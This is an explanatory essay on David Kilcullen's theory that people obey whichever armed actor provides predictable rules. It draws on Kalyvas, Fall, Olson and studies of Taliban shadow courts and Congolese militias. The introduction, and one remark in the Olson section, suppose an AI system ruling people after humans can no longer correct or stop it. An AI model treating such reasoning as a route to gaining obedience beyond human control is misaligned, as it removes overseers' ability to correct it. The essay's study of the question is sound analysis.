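# Competitive control theory: do people obey whoever provides predictable order, and could that be an AI?

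## What does the theory of competitive control claim?

Competitive control is a theory of why civilians in violent places come to obey one armed group and not another. David Kilcullen, a former Australian soldier who became an adviser on guerrilla war, devoted a chapter to it in his book *Out of the Mountains* (2013). He argues that people in danger obey whoever gives them rules they can count on, even if they dislike the rules or the ruler. Kilcullen had gangs, militias and governments in mind, but his claim depends so little on who the ruler is that it might also apply to an AI system that kept the power on and the shops stocked after humans had lost the means to correct or stop it. Whether it does depends on exactly what Kilcullen claims, which is less settled than this summary suggests.

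### One theory for gangs, militias and insurgents

Kilcullen worked for the Australian and US governments for twenty-four years, and in 2007 he was senior adviser to General David Petraeus in Iraq. By June 2011, when Bernard and Siegrist (2011) interviewed him for *Interview with David Kilcullen*, he had come to doubt that "counter-insurgency" was a good name for his work. War zones by then usually held a mix of armed groups rather than one rebel movement facing one government, and the drug gangs, smugglers and rebels among them used much the same methods whatever their aims.

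*Out of the Mountains* applied that idea to cities. According to the New York Journal of Books review, Kilcullen built the book on four trends: population growth, the move to cities, the crowding of those cities along coasts, and the spread of phones and the internet. He expected fighting to move to the cities along with the people, so that theories about rural rebels trying to take over a state would explain less and less of it. He told Manea (2013), in the interview *Future of Warfare in a Post-COIN Conflict Climate*, that he wanted a single explanation that covered insurgents, criminal groups and neighbourhood militias.

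The forecast about coasts is open to doubt. In *Pacifying Urban Insurrections*, a review of the book, Khalili points out that the most intense insurgencies in the Middle East and West Africa were in the countryside or in inland cities such as Aleppo and Mosul, with Libya the main exception. But the theory of control does not depend on the forecast, because Kilcullen regards competitive control as an enduring feature of human behaviour, found in villages and cities alike.

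### The claim and its parts

Kilcullen told Manea that when armed actors compete for a district, the one "most likely to dominate" its residents is the one they consider "best able to establish" a normative system that is consistent, predictable and broad in its methods of control. A normative system here means a set of publicly known rules tied to consistent rewards and punishments. The rule of law is one example, and a gang's code is another if the gang sticks to it. Kilcullen even describes the state this way, as the organisation that has beaten its rivals and now runs the only such system over a population.

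The theory packs together at least three claims, and they could be true or false separately.

One claim is about what people want. Kilcullen holds that in contested districts, the feeling of safety that comes with predictability outweighs everything else. He described to Bernard and Siegrist a village elder who faces several armed groups that all demand his allegiance and threaten him if he withholds it. The elder spends his days working out, moment by moment, what will keep him alive. A group that tells him exactly what to do and what to avoid, and then acts as it said it would, spares him most of that work. A weaker claim, that predictability matters a good deal alongside kinship, faith, money and fear, would be much easier to believe but would predict much less.

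The theory also claims that consistent enforcement matters more than what the rules say or whether people like the enforcer. Kilcullen's favourite example is the rules of the road. Driving is dangerous, and people can do it calmly only because everyone knows the rules and the police enforce them. Drivers can feel safe even if they despise the police. By the same reasoning, residents may despise a militia and reject its ideology but still follow its orders because life under them has become predictable.

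The traffic example illustrates the claim about liking well, but the claim about content poorly. Whether a country drives on the left or the right hardly matters so long as everybody does the same, so the content of traffic law is close to arbitrary. The example doesn't show that people would be as indifferent to the content of a levy of half the harvest or a ban on girls' schooling. They may well care what such rules require even when a ruler applies them with perfect regularity.

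Finally, the theory claims that an actor that can use the full range of means of control should beat one that can use only some of them. Kilcullen, borrowing from the historian and war correspondent Bernard Fall, arranges these means along a spectrum from persuasion to coercion, with administration (courts, mediation and basic services) in between. The New York Journal of Books gives al-Qaeda in Iraq as an example of a narrow system, which offered little besides extortion and fear. When such a group's threats stop working, it has no other means of control to rely on, whereas a group that also settles land disputes still gives people a reason to obey it.

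Because "best able" is a comparison, the theory implies that an actor can also strengthen its hold by making its rivals worse, even if its own performance stays the same. Kilcullen suggested to Manea that the Somali group al-Shabaab may have attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi partly to provoke a Kenyan crackdown on the city's Somali district, so that residents would feel they had no better choice than al-Shabaab.

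### Tivoli Gardens and Mogadishu

Kilcullen's fullest urban example is Tivoli Gardens, a poor district of Kingston, Jamaica, where residents lived under an organisation known as "the System". Kilcullen told Manea that calling it a drug-trafficking gang, as outsiders tended to, leaves out 95 per cent of what it did. He gave no source for the figure, which is best read as emphasis. The System policed the district, mediated disputes through an informal justice network, handed out jobs, and controlled access to housing, health care and government contracts. It also represented residents in their dealings with the state. In Kilcullen's reading, people felt safe under the order it enforced, and the benefits drew them in further.

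Two things complicate that reading. Some of what the System distributed, especially government contracts, came from the Jamaican state, so part of its power came from controlling access to the state's resources. Residents may also have obeyed mainly for the job or the flat, and only slightly for predictability, but the case can't separate these motives. Khalili is harsher, and writes that scholars of Jamaica would not accept such a simple and moralising sketch.

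Mogadishu bears more directly on the question of who runs a city's systems. After the Somali state collapsed in 1991, armed groups took over the city, kept its systems working and, Kilcullen says, dominated the population as a result. Yet in the same answer he credits the community with inventing the market arrangements that coped with the collapse, and notes that the Somali shilling stayed in use for twenty years without a central bank. A good deal of the predictability in Mogadishu therefore came from its residents rather than from the armed groups that had taken over the city.

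### Bernard Fall's competitive system

Kilcullen traces the idea to a 1964 lecture by Fall, which the *Naval War College Review* printed in April 1965 as *The Theory and Practice of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (Fall, 1965). Fall knew insurgency from the rebels' side. His biographer Nathaniel Moir recounts in the Modern War Institute's *The Overlooked Irregular Warfare Expert the Pentagon Should Study Today* that Fall was born in Vienna to a Jewish family that fled to France, and joined the Resistance at seventeen, after the Gestapo had murdered his father and the authorities had deported his mother to Auschwitz. He later studied the Vietnamese communists at close range, and died in 1967 when he stepped on a landmine near Hue.

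Fall argued that competent revolutionaries used guerrilla tactics to establish "a competitive system of control over the population". The French underground, for example, used them for this purpose and not to destroy the German army, which was far beyond its abilities. His formula was RW = G + P, meaning that revolutionary warfare is guerrilla warfare plus political action, with the political action primary. In his best-known phrase, a government that is losing to subversion "is not being outfought; it is being out-administered". In Vietnam, the communists out-administered the government through what Fall called parallel hierarchies, a shadow administration that ran from the village up to regional commands.

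This idea is only partly the same as Kilcullen's, though he says they are the same. Fall's revolutionaries were advancing an ideology, and he listed the ideological side of the struggle next to the administrative one. According to the Modern War Institute article, he also believed that firepower could not make up for an invading force's lack of political legitimacy. Kilcullen kept the emphasis on administration but gave beliefs a smaller role. Fall's own unit in the Resistance also had few services to offer and competed mainly by attacking collaborators, which isolated the occupiers from the population.

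### Compliance, support and legitimacy

Much of the confusion about the theory comes from failing to distinguish compliance, support and legitimacy, three things a ruler might get from people. Compliance is doing what the ruler requires, for whatever reason. Support is wanting the ruler to win, or helping it more than it can force people to. Legitimacy is the belief that the ruler has a right to be obeyed.

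People can comply with a government without supporting it or accepting its right to rule. Breekveldt and Kitzen (2021) note in *Control from the ground up* that a government may be able to get people to register as voters yet be unable to get them to pass on what they know about insurgents. For example, a farmer might register when officials come to his village because refusing would draw attention. That night he sees men burying a bomb in the road, and he tells nobody. He would not mind if the government fell, and he thinks it has no business ruling his valley.

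Compliance, support and legitimacy also call for different evidence. Researchers can see compliance in what people do when somebody is checking. Tips to the police are better evidence of support than tax receipts are, because people volunteer them when they wouldn't be punished for staying silent. Legitimacy is the hardest to see from outside. A researcher would have to ask people what they think they owe the ruler, or find out whether they follow its rules when they could safely break them.

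By Kilcullen's definition, the successful actor will "dominate", which is a claim only about compliance. His looser remarks go further. He told Bernard and Siegrist that the better a group is at establishing predictability, the more support it gets, and he told Manea that even a noxious group will generate a lot of support. Elsewhere in the 2011 interview, however, he spoke of insurgents who use terror to "enforce support", and enforced support is compliance. He also said that people come to like the insurgents' ideology because the insurgents are there, rather than backing the insurgents because they like the ideology. That may be true, but it is an additional claim, and evidence that people obey an orderly ruler does not establish it.

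### What would count against it

The obvious danger is circularity. If an observer decides who was "best able" to establish control by looking at who ended up in control, the theory cannot fail. Range can be abused in the same way, because any loser turns out, after the fact, to have had too narrow a spectrum. To test the theory, a researcher has to measure the rules before the outcome is known: how often a group punished the people it said it would punish, say, or which of two courts residents expected to carry out its verdicts. With such measures in hand, several findings would tell against Kilcullen:

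- People regularly side with an erratic group over a consistent one, in places where neither has a large military advantage.
- Two groups enforce their rules equally well, and people obey the one whose rules or identity they prefer. This would hit the claim about content directly.
- Rulers who rely on force alone last as long as rulers who also run courts and services.
- Consistent rules appear only after a group has driven out its rivals by force. Order would then be a product of control, and could not explain it.

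The last of these is the most serious, partly because some of Kilcullen's own evidence supports it. He relies on a finding by Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who studied violence in civil wars, that a group's presence in an area leads people there to support it, and not the reverse. But a group usually needs guns to maintain a presence. Kilcullen says only that the better rule-maker is "most likely" to win, so a single counterexample would not refute his claim, and testing it would take many cases.

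The 2011 interview raises another difficulty. Asked whether rules must come from the community, Kilcullen agreed emphatically. He said it is bad for a capital city to impose them and ten times worse for foreigners to. His example was Somalia, where foreign-led state-building failed in the south, while clans in Somaliland, in the north, negotiated their own charters and ended up with a working judiciary and peaceful transfers of power. If predictability were all that counted, it should not matter who wrote the rules. He could save the theory by replying that outsiders are inconsistent because they know too little and leave too soon. But he also said that the community has to own the process, which sounds a lot like legitimacy.

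### Three amendments

Breekveldt and Kitzen, who wrote their chapter for soldiers planning operations, accept the theory's core and propose three changes to it.

They object first to the word "establish". Armed groups usually arrive in places where customs, courts and habits already provide rules, and a group that wants control will more often adapt that system to its advantage than build a new one. Mogadishu's markets fit this pattern well. On this view, control is easier to gain, since a newcomer can inherit most of the predictability that people value.

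Their second change treats civilians as active participants, whereas the usual picture has them waiting to see whether the government or its challenger wins. Civilians flee, stay passive, arm themselves to keep everyone out, switch sides, or help all sides at once. They also care about the doctrine that will govern their daily lives. Breekveldt and Kitzen conclude that there is no single level of control. An actor may have a great deal of control for one purpose and almost none for another, as with the farmer who registers and keeps quiet. This is probably the most useful of the three changes, because it replaces the question of who controls a district with questions that someone could answer by observation.

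The chapter also draws on work suggesting that rebels will move their policies closer to civilians' preferences when they have to do so to gain support. This fits poorly with the claim that the consistency of rules matters more than their content, because rebels would have no reason to compromise on their rules if civilians did not care about the content.

Finally, Breekveldt and Kitzen want attention to shift from attitudes to behaviour. They describe an American information campaign in Afghanistan that aimed to reduce roadside bombings by showing US soldiers as friendly family men. Local attitudes to the soldiers improved, but the bombings increased. Many of the people who made and carried the bombs did it for money, and the photographs of soldiers at home had shown them how rich America was, so they made more bombs to pay for emigration. Breekveldt and Kitzen take the story from an earlier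 article and a 2017 lecture and give no figures, so this explanation is best treated as only plausible. Even if it is wrong, a warmer attitude need not change what anyone does. A commander who needs the road clear can perhaps ignore what people think, but anyone who wants to know whether obedience would outlast the ruler's power to punish has to consider it, because the same behaviour may come from fear, interest or conviction.

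### Is this "hearts and minds" again?

Some reviewers thought that Kilcullen had merely given a new name to "hearts and minds", the old slogan for winning a war by winning over the civilians. Khalili makes a similar criticism, writing that competition with the enemy for control of the population is the very principle of the American counterinsurgency doctrine that Kilcullen and his colleagues had been promoting since 2004.

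Kilcullen answers that his theory does not require anyone to like anyone. He told Bernard and Siegrist that he discourages the phrase "hearts and minds" because he associates it with the mistaken belief that a quick humanitarian benefit will make people change their minds and back the government. In his view, it is irrelevant whether locals like the foreigners. This is a fair reply to the popular meaning of the slogan, but it works less well against Khalili, who quotes Kilcullen's own "Twenty-Eight Articles", a 2006 guide for company commanders. His version of hearts and minds had already left out liking in that guide, seven years before *Out of the Mountains*. He defined "hearts" as persuading people that your success serves their interests, and "minds" as convincing them that you can protect them and that resistance is pointless. He wrote that calculated self-interest mattered, not emotion.

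The book's main addition was a wider scope, along with the emphasis on rules. Khalili also objects to the scope. She argues that a principle covering the Sicilian Mafia, Hezbollah, football supporters' clubs and governments alike makes it easy to treat every kind of disorder as a problem for soldiers. She is uneasy about the evidence too. Kilcullen and his staff gathered it during military operations or under contract to government and international agencies, and the case studies come from Caerus, the consulting firm he founded in 2010. His own cases should therefore count for less than those of researchers with no stake in the theory, though this doesn't make the theory false. Kilcullen told Manea that the theory was "just a start", and that he had taken Kalyvas's ideas, set them within a theory of rules, and tested them in the field on groups that Kalyvas had not studied.

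## Why would people obey rules they dislike, and why would a ruler keep to them?

Kilcullen's village elder wants to know what will keep him alive, so he prefers a strict armed group to an erratic one. That preference doesn't explain why he would keep obeying rules that cost him money when he could probably get away with breaking them, or why the armed group would punish only what it had said it would punish. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have proposed answers to both questions, and they differ considerably on what a ruler has to do.

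### Obedience tends to follow control

Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, classifies territory in a country at war by who can move about in it safely. The government controls areas where its soldiers and officials can go anywhere by day and night. Rebels control areas where they can keep those soldiers and officials out by day and night, so the state can neither tax nor draft anyone. In the contested areas between these, a garrison might hold a village by day and lose it every evening. Kalyvas also uses a finer scale, which Air University Press describes in its review of the book. It has five zones, from total government control, through dominant and contested control, to total rebel control.

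His main hypothesis is that the more control an armed group has over an area, the more the people there will collaborate with it, largely regardless of what they thought of it before. By collaboration he means anything from paying taxes to joining the group or informing on its enemy, so the term covers both compliance and some kinds of support.

Nicaragua comes close to a natural experiment, because the Sandinistas fought there first as rebels and later as the government. As rebels in the 1970s, they relied on remote mountain districts while the old regime held the towns. In the 1980s they held the towns, and many of the same mountain districts backed the new rebels, the contras. Both times, people in the mountains sided with the rebels and people in the towns sided with whichever army was stationed there. Kalyvas also cites research on a region of northern Greece, where a village's distance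 from the main army base almost perfectly predicted how many of its men joined the Communist-led resistance in 1942–44. The village's Communist vote in 1936 was a poor predictor, though earlier preferences did seem to explain the remaining differences between villages equally far from the base.

He acknowledges that much of his other evidence is anecdotal. He also accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other, since a popular group often finds it easier to take a village.

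He is careful not to infer attitudes from behaviour. A rice farmer in Hiep Hoa, in South Vietnam, could find himself at a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government-run election the next morning. The Vietcong would then report that 90 per cent of the villagers supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all of them for anti-communists. Neither figure is much evidence of what the farmer wanted. Sympathy and behaviour differed even more clearly among the Vietnamese peasants whom the government forcibly moved into camps. Many came to sympathise with the Vietcong because of the move, but the camps never became a security problem and most of the refugees cooperated with the authorities.

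Kalyvas identifies seven ways that controlling an area leads people there to collaborate. The most obvious is fear. A group in control can also protect people from its rival's revenge, keep lists of inhabitants and notice strangers, hand out benefits it could previously only promise, and look like the eventual winner. If it stays for years, young people grow up hearing only its side. Its rivals may also come to treat everyone in the area as an enemy, which leaves residents with nobody else to turn to.

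Whether villagers inform depends heavily on whether they expect the soldiers to stay. In February 1949 a British military attaché visited the Peloponnese, where the Greek army was clearing out communist guerrillas. He reported that villagers were surly and suspicious for the first few days, but began to pass on intelligence once they realised that the soldiers meant to remain. So although tips are better evidence of support than taxes are, they also depend on who can protect the informant.

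Compliance can eventually turn into belief. In one small town in northern Spain, the number of people who failed to perform their Easter duties fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937, after Franco's Nationalists had taken the town. Repression and fear explain the initial drop. But while the generation that ran the town before the war was divided between Republicans and Nationalists, the next one was united and Nationalist. Someone surveying that later generation would have found that people thought the regime legitimate, and might have wrongly concluded that they had obeyed it for that reason.

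All this is a problem for Kilcullen's theory. Kalyvas thinks that control depends mainly on military strength, which often depends on terrain, so governments tend to hold the towns and rebels the hills, whatever the people there prefer. He also argues that as a war drags on, violence comes to matter more than benefits, because there is less to hand out and few benefits are worth the risk of a reprisal. A wide range of services would then mostly be something a side can provide once it controls territory, rather than a way to gain that control.

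Rules still matter because armies almost never have enough soldiers to watch everybody. Kalyvas gives the example of one part of the occupied Soviet Union, where the Germans had under 1,700 men to guard 43,000 square miles and over 1,500 settlements. A force that small has to make people expect that they will suffer if they defy it and be safe if they don't.

### When obeying is the safer choice

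Suppose that a villager is deciding whether to defy the militia that runs his village, perhaps by hiding grain from its tax collector. Let *b* be what he gains by defying it and *H* the harm he suffers if the militia punishes him. Let *q* be the chance that it punishes him if he defies it, and *p* the chance that it punishes him even though he has complied. Complying then costs him *pH* on average, and defying costs him *qH* less the gain *b*. He does better to obey when

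(q − p)H > b.

Kalyvas makes the argument in words. The inequality is shorthand for it, and the numbers here are illustrative. Let *H* be 100 and *b* be 10. The militia punishes 30 per cent of the people who defy it, but because it acts on rumour, it also punishes 25 per cent of those who comply. The left side is (0.30 − 0.25) × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so people defy the militia. If the militia then starts holding fair trials, at which innocent people can usually clear themselves, *p* falls to 0.02. The left side rises to 28 and people obey, even though the militia is no harsher and no better at catching offenders than before.

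Greater brutality would do much less. With *p* still at 0.25, doubling the harm to 200 raises the left side only to 10, which equals the gain from defiance. And if the militia becomes more brutal by shooting more people on suspicion, *p* will probably rise too. Once *p* equals *q*, no amount of harm makes obedience worthwhile. If complying is more dangerous than defying, harsher punishment makes defiance more attractive.

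Kalyvas, drawing on the work of Jan Gross, describes something like the last case in occupied Poland. Members of the resistance took care to avoid street round-ups, carried better identity papers and had answers ready for the police. If the Germans caught them, their organisation might have the money for a bribe. People outside the resistance often assumed that their innocence would protect them, and took fewer precautions. In Italy in 1944, German soldiers shot even a Fascist who had come to his front door to welcome them.

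Grasse, Sexton and Wright apply the same reasoning to rebel courts in *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (2024). If a civilian expects the rebels to hurt him whether or not he informs on them, he may as well inform and hope that the government wins. If he can prove his innocence, keeping quiet is safer. The Irish Republican Army had this problem with its own members, some of whom defected because they feared being falsely accused of informing. It used courts-martial, where the accused could contest the charge, partly to reassure the rest. But because a court protects the innocent, rebels can also punish more informers without provoking a backlash, so total coercion may increase.

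To keep *p* low, the ruler has to know who did what. It learns this mostly from residents, who will talk only if they think it can protect them. (They may also want something in return, and some researchers model information as something civilians trade for services.) A rival can make people stop obeying by issuing its own threats. Suppose that, in the example with fair trials, a second militia has a 20 per cent chance of catching anyone who cooperates with the first, and also inflicts a harm of 100. Defying the first militia now saves the villager another 20, which raises *b* from 10 to 30, more than the 28 that made him obey. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout, and came home to find that the rebels had killed his three sons and kidnapped his daughter.

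This is why Kalyvas expects selective punishment mainly where one side is dominant but not in full control. On evenly contested ground few people dare to inform, and under total control there is little defiance left to punish.

Selective punishment also takes a lot of resources. In an earlier article, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argued that armed groups punish people indiscriminately, even though it often backfires, mainly because it takes far fewer resources. A ruler may therefore break its own rules because it lacks the resources for the informers and administrators it would need to keep them.

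Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, since nobody has made the controlled comparisons that would settle it, and some detailed studies have found that such violence worked better than people usually think. He also limits the claim to civil war. A dictator with no rival can sometimes rule by random terror, because people who have nowhere to defect to may become passive. In the inequality, *b* is then close to zero, so even a small gap between *q* and *p* is enough. A ruler who faces competition therefore has a reason to be fair that a monopolist lacks.

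People's beliefs matter more than the ruler's actions. Kalyvas points out that a group can pick isolated victims at random and pretend they were guilty. As long as the neighbours believe it, this deters them as well as punishing only the guilty would.

### Neighbours who do the punishing

The argument so far assumes a ruler strong enough to punish people itself. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) ask how rules could work without such a ruler. In a separate literature review, they complain that writers on the rule of law usually assume either that a government punishes offenders or that people have a taste for fairness or for obeying the law. The first assumption can't explain obedience in places without such a government, and the second doesn't explain why people have that taste.

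In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the threat of "collective punishment" deters wrongdoers. By this they mean that many people, each acting independently, refuse to deal with someone who has done wrong, not that a whole village suffers reprisals. They cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe as examples of legal order that apparently existed without a central body to enforce it.

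The difficulty is getting people to act together. Imagine a flour merchant who can gain 35 by giving short weight (again, the numbers are invented). Each customer who stops buying from him costs him 10, so cheating becomes unprofitable only if at least four leave. A customer who leaves has to walk to the next village, and leaving alone achieves nothing, so she will leave only if she expects at least three others to do the same. The customers must therefore agree on what counts as cheating, but they may disagree about whether the merchant has committed fraud or just driven a hard bargain.

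Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that gives everyone a common way to classify conduct as wrongful or not. They argue that the need to coordinate explains several features people associate with law. The rules must be public, so that each customer knows the others know them. They must be general and reasonably clear, so that people who apply them separately to a new case reach the same answer. They must also be stable, because a customer who acts on last year's rule while everyone else acts on this year's makes the walk for nothing.

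An armed group that held power this way would need fewer guns and informers than if it did all the punishing itself. For example, a militia that publishes standard weights and settles arguments about them can leave much of the enforcement to shoppers.

But residents will help enforce a rule only if doing so leaves them better off. Shoppers have a reason to boycott a seller who cheats, but they have no reason to shun a neighbour who hides grain from the militia's tax collector. The model can therefore explain why people enforce a rule they are glad to have overall, even if it irritates them in a particular case. It doesn't explain why they would enforce a rule that benefits only the ruler, which counts against Kilcullen's claim that consistency matters more than content.

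The mechanism also fails when offenders don't need their neighbours' business, as with a passing stranger or a man with his own gunmen. It is likely to fail on contested ground too, because people don't know which of two rival sets of rules others will follow.

Public rules may also restrain a ruler who would rather break them. If a militia announces a tax of one sack of grain in ten, every farmer learns at once what would count as theft. If it then takes three in ten, each farmer knows that the others have noticed, which makes it easier for them all to hide grain or turn to a rival. This argument extends Hadfield and Weingast's model, which has no ruler, and is not one of their results.

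### Winners who need the ruler to stay

Some disputes can't be settled by agreement, because whoever loses will go back on the deal. In the Afghan district of Ghaziabad, two families had quarrelled over a forest for so long that the whole village suffered from the insecurity. They had tried arbitration, but the loser ignored the ruling and went unpunished. Taliban judges then decided the case and threatened arson if either family violated the judgment. According to Grasse and colleagues, even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved, because it ended the feud.

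The winner of such a case gains what Grasse and colleagues call a vested interest in the Taliban's survival. If the government came back, the losing family could ask it to overturn the verdict, and might take revenge. The neighbours have a stake too, since their peace depends on someone continuing to enforce the ruling. Grasse and colleagues compare this with medieval England, where the king extended legal protection to politically vulnerable areas during civil conflict. Subjects couldn't count on a new king to maintain their rights, so they had a strong incentive to support the one who had granted them.

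This mechanism can produce support as well as compliance, because people who benefit from a verdict want the ruler to prevail. They can want this without liking the ruler or believing it has a right to govern.

Verdicts may not win a ruler more friends than enemies. In Andar district, two families disputed a vineyard for years. They agreed that one had sold the other a neighbouring plot in the 1950s, but the buyers claimed the sale had included the vineyard. A local Taliban judge ordered everyone to produce their papers, and after two days he ruled for the sellers. If the vineyard was worth about as much to one family as to the other, the ruling gave one family a reason to want the Taliban to stay and the other an equal reason to want them gone.

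Any net gain has to come from ending the quarrel. Both families can stop spending money and effort on it, and the neighbours get some peace. The loser may also accept the result. Grasse and colleagues quote a man who lost his case before a Taliban court but said he wasn't upset with the judges, because they had followed the Sharia. The law's content and religious standing made a difference to him that enforcement alone would not have made.

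The ruler mainly has to be likely to stay in power. A verdict is of little use to a family, and risky to rely on, if the ruler may be gone by spring. The ruler also has to be the only one who would uphold the verdict. If a government promised to honour the Taliban's land rulings and people believed it, the winners would have much less reason to fear that government's return. The mechanism also weakens when a ruling succeeds. Once the losing family has accepted it and a new generation has grown up with the boundary, nobody needs the Taliban to enforce it.

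People can also want a ruler to stay but do nothing to help. The family with the vineyard has a lot to lose and might take some risk, but each neighbour has only a small stake and can enjoy the quiet while leaving the risks to others.

### Why a bandit would settle down

Robbing people is quicker than governing them, which requires expensive trials, judges and garrisons. The best-known explanation of why an armed ruler would pay for order anyway comes from the economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). One of his examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people under him but also suppressed bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have much preferred him to the bandits.

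Olson begins with a roving bandit, who takes everything he can find because the next bandit will take anything he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit monopolizes theft in one place and returns every year, so he gains if people have a reason to plant. He therefore takes only part of the harvest and keeps other thieves away. He will also build a road if his share of the extra output covers the cost.

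The table describes an invented valley that would grow 100 sacks of grain a year if nobody taxed it. The more farmers expect to lose, the less they plant, and they also plant less when they can't predict the loss.

| What the bandit does | Yearly harvest | His yearly take | Total after 6 harvests | Total after 10 harvests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes everything | 100, then 10 | 100, then 10 | 150 | 190 |
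| Takes a fixed 30 per cent | 80 | 24 | 144 | 240 |
| Takes a fixed 70 per cent | 30 | 21 | 126 | 210 |
| Takes 30 per cent on average, but unpredictably | 50 | 15 | 90 | 150 |

The fixed levy of 30 per cent yields more than the levy of 70 per cent because the harvest is much bigger. It also yields nine sacks a year more than the unpredictable levy, although both take the same share on average. So in this example the ruler profits from predictability itself, which is the closest Olson's argument comes to Kilcullen's.

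The total from the moderate levy overtakes the total from plunder only in the seventh harvest, so a bandit who expects a rival to drive him out within five years gains more by seizing everything now. Olson draws the same conclusion about autocrats in general. An autocrat who doesn't expect to last will behave like a roving bandit, even if he is settled in one place.

This is in tension with Kalyvas's argument. People can defect to a rival, which makes fair punishment more valuable to the ruler. But a rival also shortens the time over which the ruler can expect to collect taxes, which makes theft more attractive. Which effect is larger probably depends on how secure the ruler feels. A group that is losing ground quickly may become more predatory when it most needs people's cooperation.

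The monopoly is essential too. If three militias each take 30 per cent of the same harvest, the farmers keep only a tenth of it and will soon stop planting. No single militia has much reason to cut its levy, because the other two would collect most of the benefit.

Above all, the bandit has to need what people produce. A ruler who lives on a foreign subsidy has much less reason to care whether farmers plant, and it is unclear whether an AI system would need anyone's output. In Olson's argument, even a bandit who needs what people produce leaves them only as much as maximises his own take.

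### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's idea in *On the Origins of the State* (2020). He gathered data on where armed groups in eastern Congo had settled, what they taxed and how they treated people, and examined what changed when the world price of a local mineral rose. A Congolese militia has little influence over world prices, so if armed groups settle in mining areas just after the price goes up, the extra revenue is a more likely explanation than a change in the local population.

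He compared coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. Both are valuable, but gold is easy to hide, while coltan is too bulky for miners to hide easily. The price of coltan rose several-fold in 2000 and collapsed the following year.

When demand for coltan surged, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts to tax the ore, and provided protection. When gold became more valuable, they did not settle at the gold mines in the same way, presumably because miners could hide their output. They moved to the villages where miners spent their earnings and introduced mining permits, taxes and administrations. In both cases they governed where they could see something to tax, so a lack of information limits a stationary bandit much as it limits a ruler who wants to punish selectively.

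Sánchez de la Sierra also found that people were better off when the group that settled was a local militia or a unit of the Congolese army. The effect depended on what the group wanted, so settling did not by itself make an armed group good for the people it taxed. By Olson's logic, an armed group would also gain little by protecting a village with neither minerals nor miners' wages.

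## Did the Taliban's courts win people over?

Taliban verdicts gave some families a reason to want the movement to stay. It is harder to tell whether the courts changed many people's minds, but there is unusually good data from the Afghan war. The Taliban ruled Afghanistan from 1996 until the American-led invasion of 2001, fought the new government for most of the next twenty years, and retook Kabul in August 2021. During the insurgency they ran shadow courts, which competed with the state's courts to hear villagers' disputes. The data suggest that the shadow courts shifted opinion towards the Taliban, but only by a few percentage points, and that the Taliban intimidated more civilians in the same districts at the same time.

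### How a case reached a judge

Jackson (2018), in *Life under the Taliban shadow government*, dates the Taliban's first working judges to about 2006, before the movement offered any other service. She cites an estimate of 500 judges by 2010. She interviewed 162 people, split fairly evenly between Taliban members, officials and aid workers, and civilians who had lived under Taliban rule.

Some districts had a permanent court with a jail. In others, the judges travelled. The Taliban left telephone numbers in villages and drove a judge in when somebody called. Villagers could also take a letter to the Taliban's district governor, who summoned the other party. The governor settled small matters himself and sent for the judge for anything larger. The judge tried mediation first. If that failed, he heard witnesses, read each side's written account and ruled. People told Jackson that a judge might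 arrive by motorcycle within hours and finish the case by the end of the day.

The Taliban appointed judges from outside the area and moved them around the country, so that local families had less chance to bribe or befriend them. Most came from religious schools in Afghanistan and Pakistan. They applied Sharia, whose principles villagers broadly knew, together with local custom. They also used more common sense and political judgement than they liked to admit. One judge told Jackson that he urged the families of murder victims to forgive the killer, because an execution could start a cycle of revenge.

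The Taliban backed their verdicts with threats, often against relatives as well. In one case reported by IWPR, a news organisation, a woman complained to the Taliban about an abduction and named the main culprit. Within minutes they summoned his father and gave him 30 days to appear in court with his son, or they would punish both. The son soon came back with the abducted woman.

The system was less tidy than the Taliban described. Sahil Afghan, who studied Andar district in 2020 for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, learned of four cases that had each reached the Taliban by a different route. One family went to a judge in a nearby village, one man went to the civilian governor, a murder victim's relatives went to a military commander, and a villager whose neighbour had destroyed part of a road asked a local fighter. The next step was more regular, in that the Taliban issued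 a slip of paper ordering both sides to appear and argue their claims. So a villager in Andar had a fair idea of how his case would go, even though he couldn't easily predict who would hear it.

One of the four was the vineyard dispute. Grasse and colleagues say the sellers won, but in Sahil Afghan's original account the buyer won because he had documents and the seller's nephew had none. The buyer's son told the story, so it reflects the winning side's view of Taliban justice.

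The judges also postponed some cases. One man claimed 16 to 18 hectares that a whole community lived on, because he had been collecting firewood from an unused part of it. The Taliban court said that disputes that were this large and more than ten years old would have to wait until the war was over. Until then, he could take firewood but not plant anything. This rule probably spared the Taliban some enemies, since a verdict would have angered either a persistent claimant or an entire community.

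### The house in Kandahar

A property dispute in Kandahar City went through all three kinds of court that Afghans could use. The two men involved described it in Gulf News' *Taliban justice gains favour as official Afghan courts fail*, a reprint of a 2015 New York Times report. Matiullah Khan built a house on the edge of the city and rented it to Mohammad Aywaz. Soon after moving in, Aywaz said he would never leave, because the land had been his before Khan built on it.

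Khan and Aywaz first went to the government's courts, where they each spent more than $1,000 on lawyers and got no decision. They then asked tribal elders, who found for Khan, but Aywaz ignored them. Finally Khan turned to the Taliban. Both men took their evidence and witnesses to a house in Chaman, a Pakistani border town, and three hours later the judges ruled for Khan. Aywaz had relied on a small sign he had placed on the land, but the judges told him that a sign did not establish possession and that he would have needed to put up a proper building. He lost the house, but he told the reporter that the reasoning made sense to him.

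The elders and the Taliban had reached the same verdict, but only the Taliban's held. This supports Kilcullen's claim that enforcement matters more than the content of the rules. Going to the elders was cheap and familiar, but they could not make the loser obey. There were also too many councils of elders. Afghan Eye's review *How the Taliban Won?* (2023) recounts the argument of Adam Baczko, a political scientist who wrote a book about the Taliban's courts, that anyone unhappy with one council's decision could go to another.

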